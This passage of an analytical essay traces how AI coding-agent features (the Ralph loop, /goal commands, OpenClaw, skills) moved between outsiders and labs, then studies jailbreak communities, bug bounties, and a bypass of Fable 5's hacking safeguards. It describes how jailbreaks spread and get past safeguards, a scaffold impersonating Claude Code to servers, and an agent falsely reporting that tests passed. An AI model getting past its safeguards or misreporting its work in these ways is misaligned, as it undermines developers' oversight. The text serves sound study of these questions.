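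Barbaste and colleagues checked each agent's list of required software and searched its code for more than a dozen such frameworks. They found none in the parts that run the agents. Even Gemini CLI doesn't use Google's own framework. They repeated the search in July and got the same result, though it could have missed a framework that an agent loads indirectly.

The open projects avoided frameworks too, so the labs weren't simply unwilling to use outsiders' work. The nearest exceptions are two open projects. Aider's optional help command uses the LlamaIndex framework to search Aider's manual, and OpenCode communicates with models through a toolkit from the company Vercel.

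A framework may save developers of coding agents too little work to be worthwhile. A basic loop takes about 100 lines, and these developers want to control exactly what the model receives. Anthropic's guide *Building Effective Agents* warned in December 2024 that frameworks can "obscure the underlying prompts and responses", which makes faults harder to find. Companies that build customer-service agents might decide differently, but the sample includes no such product.

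Labs do rely a good deal on more general open-source software. Claude Code and Gemini CLI search files with ripgrep, and Codex includes a copy of Bubblewrap, which isolates programs from the rest of the computer. These tools were useful long before today's agents existed, so the labs' use of them isn't evidence that hobbyists worked out how to build agents first.

Some framework makers have since moved towards the labs' designs. LangChain now has its own scaffold, Deep Agents, which uses the skills format. Databricks released Omnigent, an open-source program that coordinates other companies' agents. Its standard installation depends on toolkits from Anthropic and OpenAI.

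### What started outside the labs

It is also too simple to say that labs invent and everyone else follows. Barbaste and colleagues list five features that spread between April and July, and admittedly none of them clearly began in an open project. For example, Claude Code keeps some tool descriptions out of the prompt until the model searches for them, and Codex now does the same. Codex also gained an automatic reviewer for risky commands, which Claude Code already had. The number of model developers' agents with a plan mode rose from two to four.

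Part of the reported spread comes from the change in the sample. The number of agents with checkpoints, which let a user undo an agent's changes to files, rose from one to three. But the two additions, OpenCode and Hermes, were not in the April sample and could already have had checkpoints then.

Ninety days is also too short to show where most features came from. Cline, an open-source coding assistant outside the sample, has separate modes for planning and acting, but the researchers give no dates to show whether it had them before the labs did. If hobbyists invented a feature in 2025 and labs adopted it before April 2026, it would appear in both sets of code with no sign of who had it first. This may have happened with the loop that restarts an agent until its job is done.

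Developers sometimes note in code comments what they have borrowed. Hermes's developers credit OpenCode for a method of matching text during edits, Codex for automatic approval of commands, OpenClaw for a prompt, and Block's Goose for the way it supplies hints about a project. OpenCode's developers credit Cline and Gemini CLI. Open projects therefore borrow from one another as well as from labs. Barbaste and colleagues report no comments in a lab's code that credit an open project, but engineers can copy an idea without leaving a note.

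Similar designs are weak evidence of copying unless one project credits the other or reuses a distinctive name. OpenHands and Claude Code both put the unchanging part of the prompt first to benefit from caching. Barbaste and colleagues write in one place that OpenHands's developers arrived at this design independently, and in another that the developers adopted it from Claude Code. Either is plausible, because anyone who pays for repeated text has the same reason to arrange prompts this way.

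Rombaut found a similar pattern in a different sample. The 13 agents resembled one another where outside constraints left little choice. For example, every agent that let the model act for itself had ways to read, search, edit and run code. The agents differed more on unsettled questions, such as how to shorten a long history, for which they used seven strategies. Sharing the same basic tools is therefore probably weak evidence of who copied whom.

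Distinctive terms can sometimes be traced to academics. Yang and colleagues introduced the term "agent-computer interface" for SWE-agent, the Princeton scaffold that came before mini-SWE-agent. They argued that the commands a model uses need careful design, as screens do for people. SWE-agent has a SWE-bench entry dated 2 April 2024, and Anthropic's guide used the same term that December. Barbaste and colleagues credit SWE-agent with the concept in one section and Anthropic's guide in another, so even a careful study can credit a lab with outsiders' work.

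The basic loop also came from published research. Rombaut traces it to a 2023 paper by Yao and colleagues on ReAct, and all eleven agents in the larger code study use some version of it. The loop matters more than the name of a hook, but it isn't evidence of hobbyists' influence.

Outsiders can also find new uses for a convention. Google and the code-editor company Zed developed the Agent Client Protocol to let editors control agents. OpenHands's developers instead use it to run Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI as interchangeable parts inside OpenHands. Barbaste and colleagues found nobody using the protocol this way in April.

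Open projects are also trying designs that the labs' agents seem to lack. The researchers added twelve design patterns to their catalogue in July and list eight of them only in agents from outside the four model developers. Pi, for example, stores a conversation as a tree, so a user can return to an earlier point and try another approach without losing the first. Hermes and OpenHands mark text from outside sources as untrusted, to make the model less likely to follow instructions hidden in it. The count is skewed towards open projects, however, because all three agents the researchers added to the sample in July were open.

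User-innovation theory predicts that users will introduce new functions and manufacturers will make products dependable. Those eight patterns fit the first prediction fairly well, except that companies built several of them. Labs have also introduced new functions, including a sub-agent in Codex that reviews past sessions and maintains a long-term memory. On dependability, Codex and Gemini CLI have elaborate systems for isolating an agent's commands from the rest of the computer, while Pi and OpenCode have none built in. But OpenHands has also put a lot of work into isolation, and Mistral's Vibe has none, so the division of labour is much less clear than it was in scientific instruments.

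Much of what outsiders can do still depends on decisions by the labs. When someone uses Pi with a Claude subscription, it identifies itself to Anthropic's servers as Claude Code, using the same prompt opening and tool names. Anthropic could presumably block this.

A lab can also stop publishing its code. Google developed Gemini CLI in the open, and Alibaba built Qwen Code from it. In May 2026, Google announced a closed-source successor, Antigravity CLI, and on 18 June it ended Gemini CLI's service for consumers. Other developers can still use the published Gemini CLI code, but they can't read the source code of its replacement.

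## How hobbyist workflows became lab products

Two snapshots of source code can show that several agents share a feature, but they usually can't show who had it first. Establishing that requires a dated history, ideally one in which someone at a lab acknowledges where the idea came from. The best-documented history is that of a short script named after Ralph Wiggum, a dim but persistent boy in *The Simpsons*.

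### A script that never gives up

Huntley, in *Inventing the Ralph Wiggum Loop*, traces the method to February 2025. Geoffrey Huntley, an Australian programmer, had been writing detailed specifications and having a model build software from them, and he realised that the work was regular enough to repeat without him. He demonstrated it that summer to about 15 people at a meetup in San Francisco. Dex (2026), in *A Brief History of Ralph*, gives the date as 19 June, though Huntley remembers July. Dex Horthy, who runs the start-up HumanLayer, was in the audience. Huntley published the script in July:

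`while :; do cat PROMPT.md | npx --yes @sourcegraph/amp ; done`

The Ralph script passes the contents of a file, PROMPT.md, to a coding agent called Amp. Whenever Amp exits, the script starts it again with the same file, until somebody stops the loop. Every run begins with an empty context window, so the agent can learn about earlier runs only from what they left on disk, such as code, specifications and a list of remaining tasks. Huntley's *everything is a ralph loop* quotes his original post, where he wrote that Ralph "performs one task per loop".

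The original command, as published, sends only the prompt file each round, so an error message from one round reaches the next only if the agent saves it or the same test fails again. VentureBeat instead describes the original as a script that feeds all of the model's output, including its errors, into the next round.

Early results were mixed. Dex and a colleague used the method in August 2025 to produce six code repositories overnight. He also ran it for six hours to tidy a messy codebase, and his team liked the result but never merged it because other changes had made it out of date. His attempt to build a personal productivity app failed because the specifications were wrong and he hadn't read them.

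Huntley is an awkward example of a hobbyist. According to his biography, he was once a technology lead at the trading firm Optiver, and Amp is a commercial product. By the time GPT-5 came out in August 2025, he was in an office with colleagues, tuning a scaffold and comparing notes with a competitor across the road. If a start-up was already paying him for such work in July, the script would count as a start-up employee's invention if classified by its builder's affiliation. Either way, he was a user innovator, because he built it for his own use and gave it away.

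### What Anthropic kept and what it changed

Anthropic released a plugin called ralph-wiggum for Claude Code in late 2025. The evidence of Huntley's influence is about as strong as it could be. In their note on the change, preserved in a copy on the code-hosting site GitCode, the developers named Huntley and wrote that the plugin implements his technique. VentureBeat credits Boris Cherny, Claude Code's creator, with making it official.

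Dex puts the release in December, but the relative dates in the GitCode copy suggest November. The developers wrote that they were moving the plugin from an internal marketplace to the public one, so people at Anthropic had a version before the public did. The idea therefore reached the lab sooner than the public lag of four or five months implies.

Anthropic's description of the plugin lists some successes, including the six repositories and Cursed, a programming language Huntley built over several months. Both predate the plugin's public release, so Anthropic was citing outsiders' results with the method rather than results from its own version.

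The plugin also works differently, using a hook that runs whenever Claude Code is about to stop. If the agent hasn't produced an agreed phrase, such as "DONE", the hook blocks the exit and sends the original prompt again. This all happens in one session, so the text from every round accumulates.

Suppose the prompt and specifications take up 15,000 tokens, each round of work adds 45,000, and the model's context window holds 200,000. In Huntley's version, every round starts at 15,000 tokens and ends at 60,000. In the plugin, the conversation reaches 195,000 tokens after four rounds, and Claude Code has to compress it during the fifth. Over those four rounds, the average request is about 37,500 tokens in Huntley's version and 105,000 in the plugin, although caching removes much of the extra cost.

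Critics object mainly to compression. *Ralph Wiggum (and why Claude Code's implementation isn't it)*, notes on a discussion between Huntley and Horthy, explains that the model's summary can drop specifications, goals or completed tasks. The plugin resends the original prompt, but a specification the agent read in the second round may be lost. The software consultancy codecentric adds that a model's output gets worse as its context fills up, even before any compression. Horthy thinks Anthropic copied the endless running but missed the point, which was to divide the work into small pieces with separate contexts.

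That criticism is plausible, but nobody in this dispute has tested it properly. Horthy ran both versions side by side on 1 January 2026, and five days later he still hadn't checked which results, if any, solved his problem. Fresh contexts also have drawbacks. Huntley calls his own method "incredibly inefficient" because the agent must reload the specifications every time. A job that depends on remembering why an earlier attempt failed might go better in a single session, unless the agent writes good notes.

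Ralph became a craze in the last weeks of 2025. Anthropic had recently released its plugin and a new model, Claude Opus 4.5. Huntley thinks the craze began because programmers had time to experiment over Christmas, not because of either release. All three happened within about six weeks, so the timing doesn't show which mattered most. Anthropic's *Ralph Loop*, the plugin's download page under its later name, lists 196,527 installations, but there is no comparable figure for people who copied the script.

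### From a script to a standard command

OpenAI added a /goal command to Codex in version 0.128.0, released on 30 April 2026. The user specifies a result, and Codex works until it either judges that it has succeeded or uses up a token budget. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI v0.128*, reported that users had requested persistent goals for months. Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, described the command as OpenAI's own version of the Ralph loop. The command was experimental until 21 May, when OpenAI made it generally available in the Codex app, editor extension and command-line version, according to gihyo.jp (2026).

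Anthropic's release notes list a command with the same name in Claude Code 2.1.139, from the week of 11–15 May. Two weeks is very little time to copy a feature, and Anthropic already had most of the mechanism from the plugin. Anthropic's documentation describes /goal as a wrapper around the same kind of hook that the plugin used. OpenAI's choice of name may have influenced Anthropic's, but the mechanism probably didn't come from OpenAI.

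The two commands differ in which model decides whether the work is finished. In Codex, the working model decides, and it is prompted to check the goal against test results, files and other evidence first. Claude Code sends the goal and the conversation to a second, smaller model, which classifies the goal as met, not yet met or impossible. The second model can't run commands or open files, so if the agent wrongly reports that all tests passed, it can detect the error only from the rest of the conversation.

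Neither lab's guide to the command mentions Huntley. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* distinguishes the feature from "a simple loop", because Codex continues only when nothing else is pending and the user hasn't typed anything. These conditions improve control. But both commands continue a single conversation, as the plugin did, so neither lab has adopted the fresh start that Huntley and Horthy consider essential.

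The idea then returned to an open project, Nous Research's Hermes, which also has a /goal command. Nous Research's *Persistent Goals (/goal)* calls the command a version of the Ralph loop "directly inspired by" the Codex command, and credits Eric Traut of OpenAI with the core idea of keeping a goal alive across turns. Huntley had published a way to do this nine months earlier. An acknowledgement may therefore credit the source a developer happened to see rather than the original inventor.

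Hermes also lets a user specify a command, such as a set of tests, that must succeed before the judging model is consulted. Neither lab's guide describes this feature. If the command fails, the agent gets the error output and tries again, up to a limit. Nous Research credits the idea to another agent, Prime-Agent. Outsiders did this reliability work, though von Hippel's studies of instruments would lead us to expect manufacturers to do it.

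By the middle of 2026, Anthropic was teaching people to work in loops. Its *Loop engineering*, published on 30 June 2026, recommends /goal for tasks with a clear finish, /loop for repeating a prompt at intervals and /schedule for running jobs in the cloud. The programmer Armin Ronacher's essay *The Coming Loop*, from the same month, opens with Cherny's remark, "My job is to write loops." Ronacher traces the practice to Huntley and finds that it works very well for translating code between languages, testing ways to make programs faster and searching for security flaws, but says it produces needlessly complicated code in software that has to last.

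### Workarounds that Cherny noticed

Cherny has described a more general way that users' habits become features of Claude Code. In the podcast interview that Alastair summarised, he said he looks for "latent demand", meaning what people already try to do with a product even though it wasn't designed for that.

His examples include CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that was part of Claude Code when Anthropic released it as a preview in February 2025. People had been writing notes about their projects and telling the model to read them, so the team made the scaffold load such a file automatically. Cherny added plan mode because users kept asking Claude to think through a change without writing any code yet. The third example is Cowork, which Anthropic released in January 2026 for people who don't program. Some of them had already learned to use a terminal so that Claude Code could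 organise files, analyse data or do other office work for them.

These stories are weaker evidence than the Ralph plugin. Cherny was recalling events afterwards, and no named outsider can confirm them. Some of the users were also his colleagues at Anthropic, who don't belong to the open community.

Outsiders had also turned similar habits into software before Anthropic did. The code editor Cursor supported project rules files in 2024. Cline added separate modes for planning and acting in January 2025, about five months before Claude Code had plan mode. Cherny credits what users typed and doesn't mention Cline. Some of those users may have learned from Cline to ask for a plan first, but they could also have thought of it themselves, since people already ask this of colleagues.

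In each of these cases, users identified a need and found a rough way to meet it. Anthropic automated that method and presented it to everyone who used the product. This is a smaller contribution than inventing the workflow, but it strongly affects how many people use it.

### OpenClaw and the hiring of its builder

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer who had already built and left a successful software company, published the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025. It ran on the user's own computer, took instructions through apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, and could start on its own at intervals to check for tasks. He called it Clawdbot until January 2026, when Anthropic objected that the name was too close to Claude. After a few days as Moltbot, it became OpenClaw. By then it had more than 100,000 stars on GitHub.

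Steinberger knew the people who were spreading Ralph. Dex Horthy recalls that Steinberger, known online as "steipete", travelled from Austria to co-host a San Francisco meetup in October 2025, where Horthy gave a five-minute talk on the loop. Huntley says the community of scaffold builders "is really small" and that apparent rivals help one another work out how new models behave. Ideas shared this way leave no trace in source code, so written credits probably understate how much builders learn from each other.

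When Steinberger joined OpenAI in February 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said Steinberger would work on the next generation of personal agents. OpenAI evidently valued what he had learned working mostly alone. It could have copied OpenClaw's published code for free, so it presumably hired him for his judgement about what to build next, or to keep him from joining a competitor.

The hire is harder to connect to a particular product. Goal mode came out about ten weeks later and, like OpenClaw, lets an agent work for hours without supervision. But Nous Research credits Traut with that feature, and it continues work on coding agents that began before Steinberger arrived. Anthropic, which didn't hire him, released the closest early equivalent of OpenClaw's interface. In March 2026 it added Channels to Claude Code, which let people message the agent through Telegram and Discord. Anthropic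 didn't credit OpenClaw, though the resemblance was obvious.

The foundation that took over OpenClaw protects the project's code more than its competitive position. Anyone can continue to develop OpenClaw, but its creator now works for a company that sells competing agents. A lab that hires the most inventive outsiders gets their new ideas as well as their existing ones, and anyone tracking who built what would then credit the new ones to the lab.

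### Who controls the subscription

A popular scaffold still needs a model, and many people paid for theirs through a subscription intended for the lab's own products. Loops make this expensive for the lab. Huntley estimates that running Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a loop costs $10.42 an hour. At that rate, eight hours a night for 30 nights would cost about $2,500, while Anthropic's most expensive individual plan cost $200 a month at the start of 2026. Huntley recalls that he and others could experiment so freely in 2025 because labs were "giving away inferencing for almost free", before they introduced quotas and caps. Inference is the computation needed to run a model, so the labs were in effect paying for some of the community's research.

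Anthropic began to restrict the use of its subscriptions in outside scaffolds in January 2026. It blocked scaffolds that identified themselves to its servers as Claude Code, and subscriptions stopped working in the open-source agent OpenCode. In February, Anthropic made explicit that logins from its consumer plans were for Claude Code and its other products, and that developers of outside tools were to use the separate service that charges per token. From 4 April, subscriptions no longer covered use through OpenClaw and similar scaffolds, whose users had to pay extra.

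Anthropic changed the price of using other people's scaffolds without having to build a better one. Overnight, a workflow that had cost nothing beyond a subscription could cost hundreds of dollars a month. The builders had no equivalent way to pressure Anthropic. In July, Pi still had code that made it identify itself as Claude Code, so its developers apparently thought the disguise was worth keeping.

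But competition limits this power. OpenAI did the opposite and let people use their ChatGPT subscriptions in OpenCode and other outside scaffolds. Someone who cared more about OpenClaw than about Claude could switch models, which is easier than rebuilding years of habits around a new scaffold. A single lab can therefore make an outside scaffold more expensive to use with its own models, but it can't shut the scaffold down while a rival offers a comparable model on better terms. If all the leading labs adopted Anthropic's policy, users of outside scaffolds would have to use open-weight models or pay per token.

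The policy also had a reasonable business case, since a flat price works only if most customers use much less than the maximum. The restrictions are good evidence that Anthropic could control access, but weaker evidence that it wanted to suppress competing scaffolds.

### Ideas that arrived before the models

In March 2023, before Huntley, AutoGPT was already pursuing goals without a person prompting it at each step. It had most of the parts of a modern agent. The user entered a role and a few goals, and the program repeatedly prompted GPT-4 for its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of that plan and the next command. It could search the web, write files and save memories, and a "continuous mode" let it act without the user approving each action.

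AutoGPT rarely finished anything difficult. It tended to repeat itself, lose track of what it had done or declare success too early, and small errors accumulated over a long run. Huntley had a similar experience with his own method. He tried generating applications from specifications with OpenAI's earlier models and gave up. When he tried again at Christmas 2024 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model wrote a working audio library in Haskell, a programming language with relatively few examples for it to copy. He described that model as "a squirrel on cocaine with a chef's knife" because it was so eager to act and so easily distracted, and he needed elaborate prompts to control it. Those prompts are not useful with newer models.

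The models mattered a great deal, but Ralph was also a better design for coding than AutoGPT. Ralph works from a written specification, clears the context after each task and checks the work with tests rather than relying on the model's own claims. Running AutoGPT's original code with a current model would show how much of its failure was due to the model. If AutoGPT then completed long programming jobs as well as Ralph, the later designers would deserve less credit.

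Computer use and deep research, which people often credit to the labs, have a similar history. In November 2023, the start-up OthersideAI published Self-Operating Computer, an open-source program that used a general model from OpenAI to look at a screen, move the cursor and type. It often clicked in the wrong place. Anthropic released computer use in October 2024, with a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could do the same things. It completed 14.9% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer work, which was nearly twice the score of the next best system.

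An open-source program called GPT Researcher began searching the web and writing reports with citations in 2023. In December 2024, Google released Deep Research, which browses the web for several minutes and writes a report. OpenAI followed on 2 February 2025 with a product of the same name, using a model it had trained to browse and reason. Within days, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, published an open imitation that used one of OpenAI's models. It scored 55% on GAIA, a test of general assistants, compared with 67% for OpenAI's product.

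Labs led in both cases if the feature has to include a model trained for the job, and outsiders led if a clumsy version with a general model counts. Counting clumsy versions is better for deciding who had the idea, but requiring a trained model is better for deciding who gave people a capability they could use, because people can't do much with a program that clicks in the wrong place most of the time.

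### Ten features and their lags

The dates below are for the earliest well-known public versions, whether or not they worked well. "Outside" includes start-ups as well as hobbyists. "Acknowledged" means that someone on the later team credited the earlier users or builders, and "copied" means that the later team reused a distinctive format.

| Feature | Outside version | Lab version | Who led, and by how long | Evidence of influence |
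|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that pursues a goal in a loop | AutoGPT, March 2023 | Claude Code, February 2025 | Outsiders, 23 months | None |
| Web research that ends in a report | GPT Researcher, 2023 | Google's Deep Research, December 2024 | Outsiders, about a year or more | None |
| Control of a screen and cursor | Self-Operating Computer, November 2023 | Anthropic's computer use, October 2024 | Outsiders, 11 months | None |
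| Project instruction file | Cursor's rules, 2024 | CLAUDE.md, February 2025 | Outsiders, at least 2 months | Acknowledged, to users in general |
| Separate planning mode | Cline, January 2025 | Claude Code, mid-2025 | Outsiders, about 5 months | Acknowledged, to users in general |
| Coding agent for office work | Users of Claude Code, 2025 | Cowork, January 2026 | Outsiders, under 11 months | Acknowledged, to users in general |
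| Restarting an agent until it finishes | Huntley, July 2025 | Anthropic's plugin, November or December 2025 | Outsiders, 4–5 months | Acknowledged, by name |
| Coding agent reached through chat apps | OpenClaw, November 2025 | Claude Code's Channels, March 2026 | Outsiders, 4 months | OpenAI hired the builder; none for Anthropic |
| Skills | Open projects, by April 2026 | Anthropic, October 2025 | Labs, up to 6 months | Copied |
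| The /goal command | Hermes, after April 2026 | Codex, 30 April 2026 | Labs, unknown | Acknowledged, by name |

Outsiders lead in eight rows, but that doesn't mean they lead 80% of the time. Most of these features are in the table because someone had already told a good story about their origins, and stories about inventive outsiders are more fun to tell. The proportion would fall if we added features that labs plainly introduced first, such as hooks and the Model Context Protocol, or if we required the outside version to work reliably.

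The lags seem to have shortened, from nearly two years for AutoGPT's loop to about four months for OpenClaw's interface. Part of that change is real, because a lab had little reason to ship an autonomous agent in 2023, when no model could run one well. But the comparison is also biased towards short lags for recent features. A workflow published in November 2025 couldn't have had a 23-month lag by December 2026. Inventions from the past year that labs will copy in 2027 aren't in the table, and their lags will be longer.

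The evidence that hobbyists influenced lab products is strongest for the Ralph loop and weakest for the oldest ideas. Labs may well have learned from AutoGPT, which almost everyone in the field had heard of, but they also had the published research on agent loops. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have built coding agents without AutoGPT. Huntley's influence is easier to establish because Anthropic named its plugin after his joke.

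### How often it happens

No representative count seems to exist, so any percentage would be a guess. The closest is the comparison of eleven agents' source code, in which none of the spreading features clearly began in an open project. It helps correct the table, but it covers one quarter and only the features that the researchers chose to catalogue.

The labs' changelogs offer a better sample, because they list what each company added whether or not it has an interesting history. Anthropic (2026) publishes one for Claude Code, and OpenAI's *Codex changelog* (2026) covers Codex. A researcher could draw entries at random from both and trace each one to its earliest public version.

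Most changelog entries would be useless for this count. Claude Code's changelog lists 59 additions between 30 October and 10 November 2026, and the great majority are warnings, billing controls and settings for administrators. About six change how the agent itself works, such as moving an outside service's long task into the background, or denying an action instead of waiting for approval. Codex's changelog for December 2025 has even more minor entries, including repairs to unreliable tests. The count would therefore need a written rule for what qualifies as a feature, and the people applying it shouldn't know where the features came from.

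The sample also has to be fairly large. If outsiders were first with a proportion *p* of features, an estimate of *p* from a random sample of *n* features has a margin of error of roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* near one half, the margin is 18 percentage points for 30 features and 10 for 100. If only one entry in ten is a real feature, finding 100 features means reading about 1,000 entries.

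Tracing each feature's origin is the hardest part. GitHub has so many projects that a long enough search will find a crude forerunner of almost any feature, so longer searches make outsiders look better. The researcher should fix the search time in advance, record separately when a feature first appeared and when it first worked, and allow "unknown" as an answer. The researcher should also count hobbyists, start-ups, academics and other labs separately, since a forerunner may come from another lab. When Codex gained support for skills in December 2025, for example, the earlier version came from Anthropic.

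Some entries also show outsiders contributing directly to a lab's product. In January 2026, OpenAI thanked a GitHub user for tracing a fault that had made some programs run at least ten times more slowly inside Codex. Another user had done the early work on a fix for pasting text on Windows. Counting only new features would miss this work, and so would assuming that users invent things and manufacturers make them reliable.

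A random sample of features from the labs' changelogs would show what share had a forerunner outside the labs. It wouldn't show how often labs adopt outsiders' ideas, because the ideas that no lab adopted aren't in those changelogs. To measure that, a researcher would need a second random sample, from the changelogs of projects such as OpenCode, Hermes and Cline, and would have to check how many of those features later appeared in a lab's product. Labs could take half of their new features from outsiders even if they adopted only 5% of what outsiders build.

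## Jailbreak communities as early finders

Anthropic turned Huntley's script into a plugin because its customers wanted what the script did. Other outsiders specialise in jailbreaking, getting a model to do what its developer has trained or configured it to refuse. Labs also want to know what jailbreakers find, but usually in order to block it.

### Innovation the maker did not want

*Harnessing the hackers* (Flowers, 2008) calls work of this kind outlaw innovation. An earlier version (Flowers, 2006) defines outlaw users as people who oppose or ignore the limits that products, technical standards or laws place on them. They can resemble lead users, since many are skilled and some want things that the wider market will want later. Manufacturers seek out lead users to learn from them, but outlaw users often hide who they are because a manufacturer may sue them.

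One of Flowers's cases is Aibo, a robotic dog that Sony released in 1999 with a fairly limited set of actions. A hobbyist known as AiboPet published software that let owners reprogram the robot, including a program that made it dance. By October 2001, Sony had sent him several letters asking him to remove files. After owners and the press took his side, Sony withdrew its objections. In 2004 it released free tools very similar to his, including an editor for dance routines.

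Sony's handheld game console, the PSP, went on sale in early 2005 without a web browser. Hackers soon found a way to use a browser contained in a game. Sony added its own browser that year, which it may have planned to do anyway, and its software updates also fixed the flaws that hackers had exploited.

### Who takes part and how finds spread

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 of the most visible jailbreakers in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. They included professors, a penetration tester, an artist and someone who did inventory at a weed farm. Most worked on models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. Some worried about what would happen if nobody tested the models openly, and one wanted to be hired to do it.

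One interviewee said the active group of jailbreakers on Twitter had at most a dozen people, who shared ideas in group chats. Companies learned from them within weeks. A member of a professional red team, which attacks a system to find its weaknesses, said the team had gone "back to square one" and copied what Twitter users were doing. This is direct evidence that amateurs were ahead, though it comes from a single interview.

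Inie and colleagues describe the activity as non-malicious, but they recruited people who jailbroke models openly, and they acknowledge that participants were unlikely to confess to crimes. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) studied communities that produce fake sexual images of real people without their consent. Users on 4chan discussed both jailbroken general-purpose models and models that anyone can download. The most prominent participants there were "genners" and "educators", while people promoting commercial tools did most of the sharing on Reddit.

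Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, measured the activity on a larger scale. They collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023, of which 1,405 were jailbreaks. The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, 79% of which shared jailbreaks only once. 28 accounts kept sharing them for more than 100 days, and the most prolific shared 36 in 250 days.

The study also counts 131 "communities", which are clusters of similar text rather than groups of people. About 91% of the clusters had fewer than nine prompts, and an average of two accounts shared each of these over 42 days. Larger clusters averaged 24 accounts and 208 days. Most ideas were therefore short-lived, while a few attracted many people who copied and altered them.

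Jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or on Discord, a chat service with many invitation-only groups, and reached other websites an average of 23 days later. One of these sites, JailbreakChat, let users upload prompts and vote on whether they worked, according to *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025). One cluster of jailbreaks took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, apparently because its users had asked one another not to post it publicly.

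Secrecy usually makes more sense for jailbreaks than for scaffolds, because publishing a jailbreak helps the lab block it, while a scaffold's publisher may get improvements back. Publishing a jailbreak should therefore appeal mostly to people who want credit, amusement or safer models, and much less to those who want to keep using it.

It is hard to say how long fixes took. One highly effective prompt stayed online for more than 240 days, but a prompt can stay online long after it stops working. When Shen and colleagues tested the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released on 6 November 2023, about 71% of the prompts succeeded less than 10% of the time. By then, the earliest widely shared family of prompts had been circulating for ten months. Altered versions of the most effective prompts still often worked.

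More recent evidence is thinner. *PrompTrend* (2025) found that 42.9% of the jailbreaks it tracked appeared first on Discord, and that defenders who watch only formal repositories see jailbreaks after users have refined them. However, jailbreaks from Discord succeeded only 2.8% of the time, and those from Reddit 2.1%. The communities may find jailbreaks early mainly because many people try many things, most of which fail. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025), which draws on more than 2 million conversations, still calls the question of how jailbreaks originate and evolve "largely unexplored".

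There is also no good count of the people involved today. *The man who breaks every AI in hours*, a personal blog post, reports that a Discord server associated with the jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator has more than 40,000 members and that BT6, the collective he leads, has 28. Membership is a poor guide to how many people contribute. In 2023, the main Reddit group for jailbreaking ChatGPT had about 13,500 members, and Shen and colleagues found jailbreaks from 183 accounts there, or 1.4%. At the same rate, 40,000 members would include about 540 contributors.

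### Bounties, contracts and jobs

In 2000, a group of digital music companies offered $10,000 to anyone who could break its copy protection. Flowers notes that winners had to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and that a team of academics later published its methods. AI labs now run similar contests.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports a test in which the company invited independent jailbreakers to attack a prototype filter. The filter guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it, about 16 hours each. To succeed fully, a participant had to get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions.

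A public challenge followed in February 2025. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions in eight days. Four teams earned a total of $55,000, and one of them passed all eight levels with a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on a wide range of forbidden requests.

Some of this work has since become more private. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited researchers to apply to attack ChatGPT's agent. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned a later bounty into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Anthropic's programme is also by invitation, but according to *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, the company has since May 2025 also accepted reports of universal jailbreaks that people find on social media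 and public forums. One stated aim in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* is to provide a single legitimate channel for such reports.

Labs also pay specialists directly. Holmes reports in *Why It Pays to Hack OpenAI and Anthropic Models* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all hired Irregular, a start-up that tests how people might misuse models. According to the blog post about Pliny, he has done short contracts for OpenAI. BT6 claims to have "shaped how the industry approaches AI security", which is plausible, but the group sells its expertise and so has an incentive to say this.

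For a 2026 study, Anthropic researchers collected 28 jailbreaks from bounty submissions, British and American government testers, and academic papers. Labs seem to depend less on strangers' posts than they did in early 2023, though some of the people they now pay probably learned their skills on jailbreak forums.

### Access to a capability and its level

A jailbreak gets past refusals the developer added through training or separate filters, without changing the model's weights. It should therefore mostly change who can use an ability, not how strong that ability is. A good scaffold, by contrast, can let a model finish tasks it would otherwise attempt and fail.

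If this is right, a jailbroken model should do no better than the same model does on questions it answers willingly. Two studies fit this prediction, since neither suggests that jailbreaking makes models smarter. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) found losses of up to 91% and no advantage for more capable models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that jailbroken Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its score on science tests, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7%. The newer result gives less reason to hope that jailbreaks leave a model too weak to be dangerous. Agents may still lose more than chatbots do, since a preliminary test by Zhu and colleagues on an agentic task showed an average loss of 40%.

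The most consequential jailbreak dispute so far depended on the same distinction. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards against hacking. Researchers at Amazon then reported a way around those safeguards, and on 12 June the US government imposed export controls. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

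According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found in Amazon's tests. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the small Haiku 4.5. If so, the bypass did not add to the hacking abilities already available or greatly increase the number of people who had them.

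Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. But Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the findings and said Anthropic wasn't paying her, went further. In remarks quoted by Willison (2026), she said it wasn't a bypass, because the researchers had asked for ordinary defensive work. She said removing the model's ability to do such work would make it worse at repairing code.

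Anthropic and several other companies are drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The proposed criteria are capability gain, the range of tasks the jailbreak opens up, the effort needed to turn it into an attack, and how easily someone could obtain it. Anthropic defines capability gain as how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, so this criterion measures access rather than the model's level of capability.

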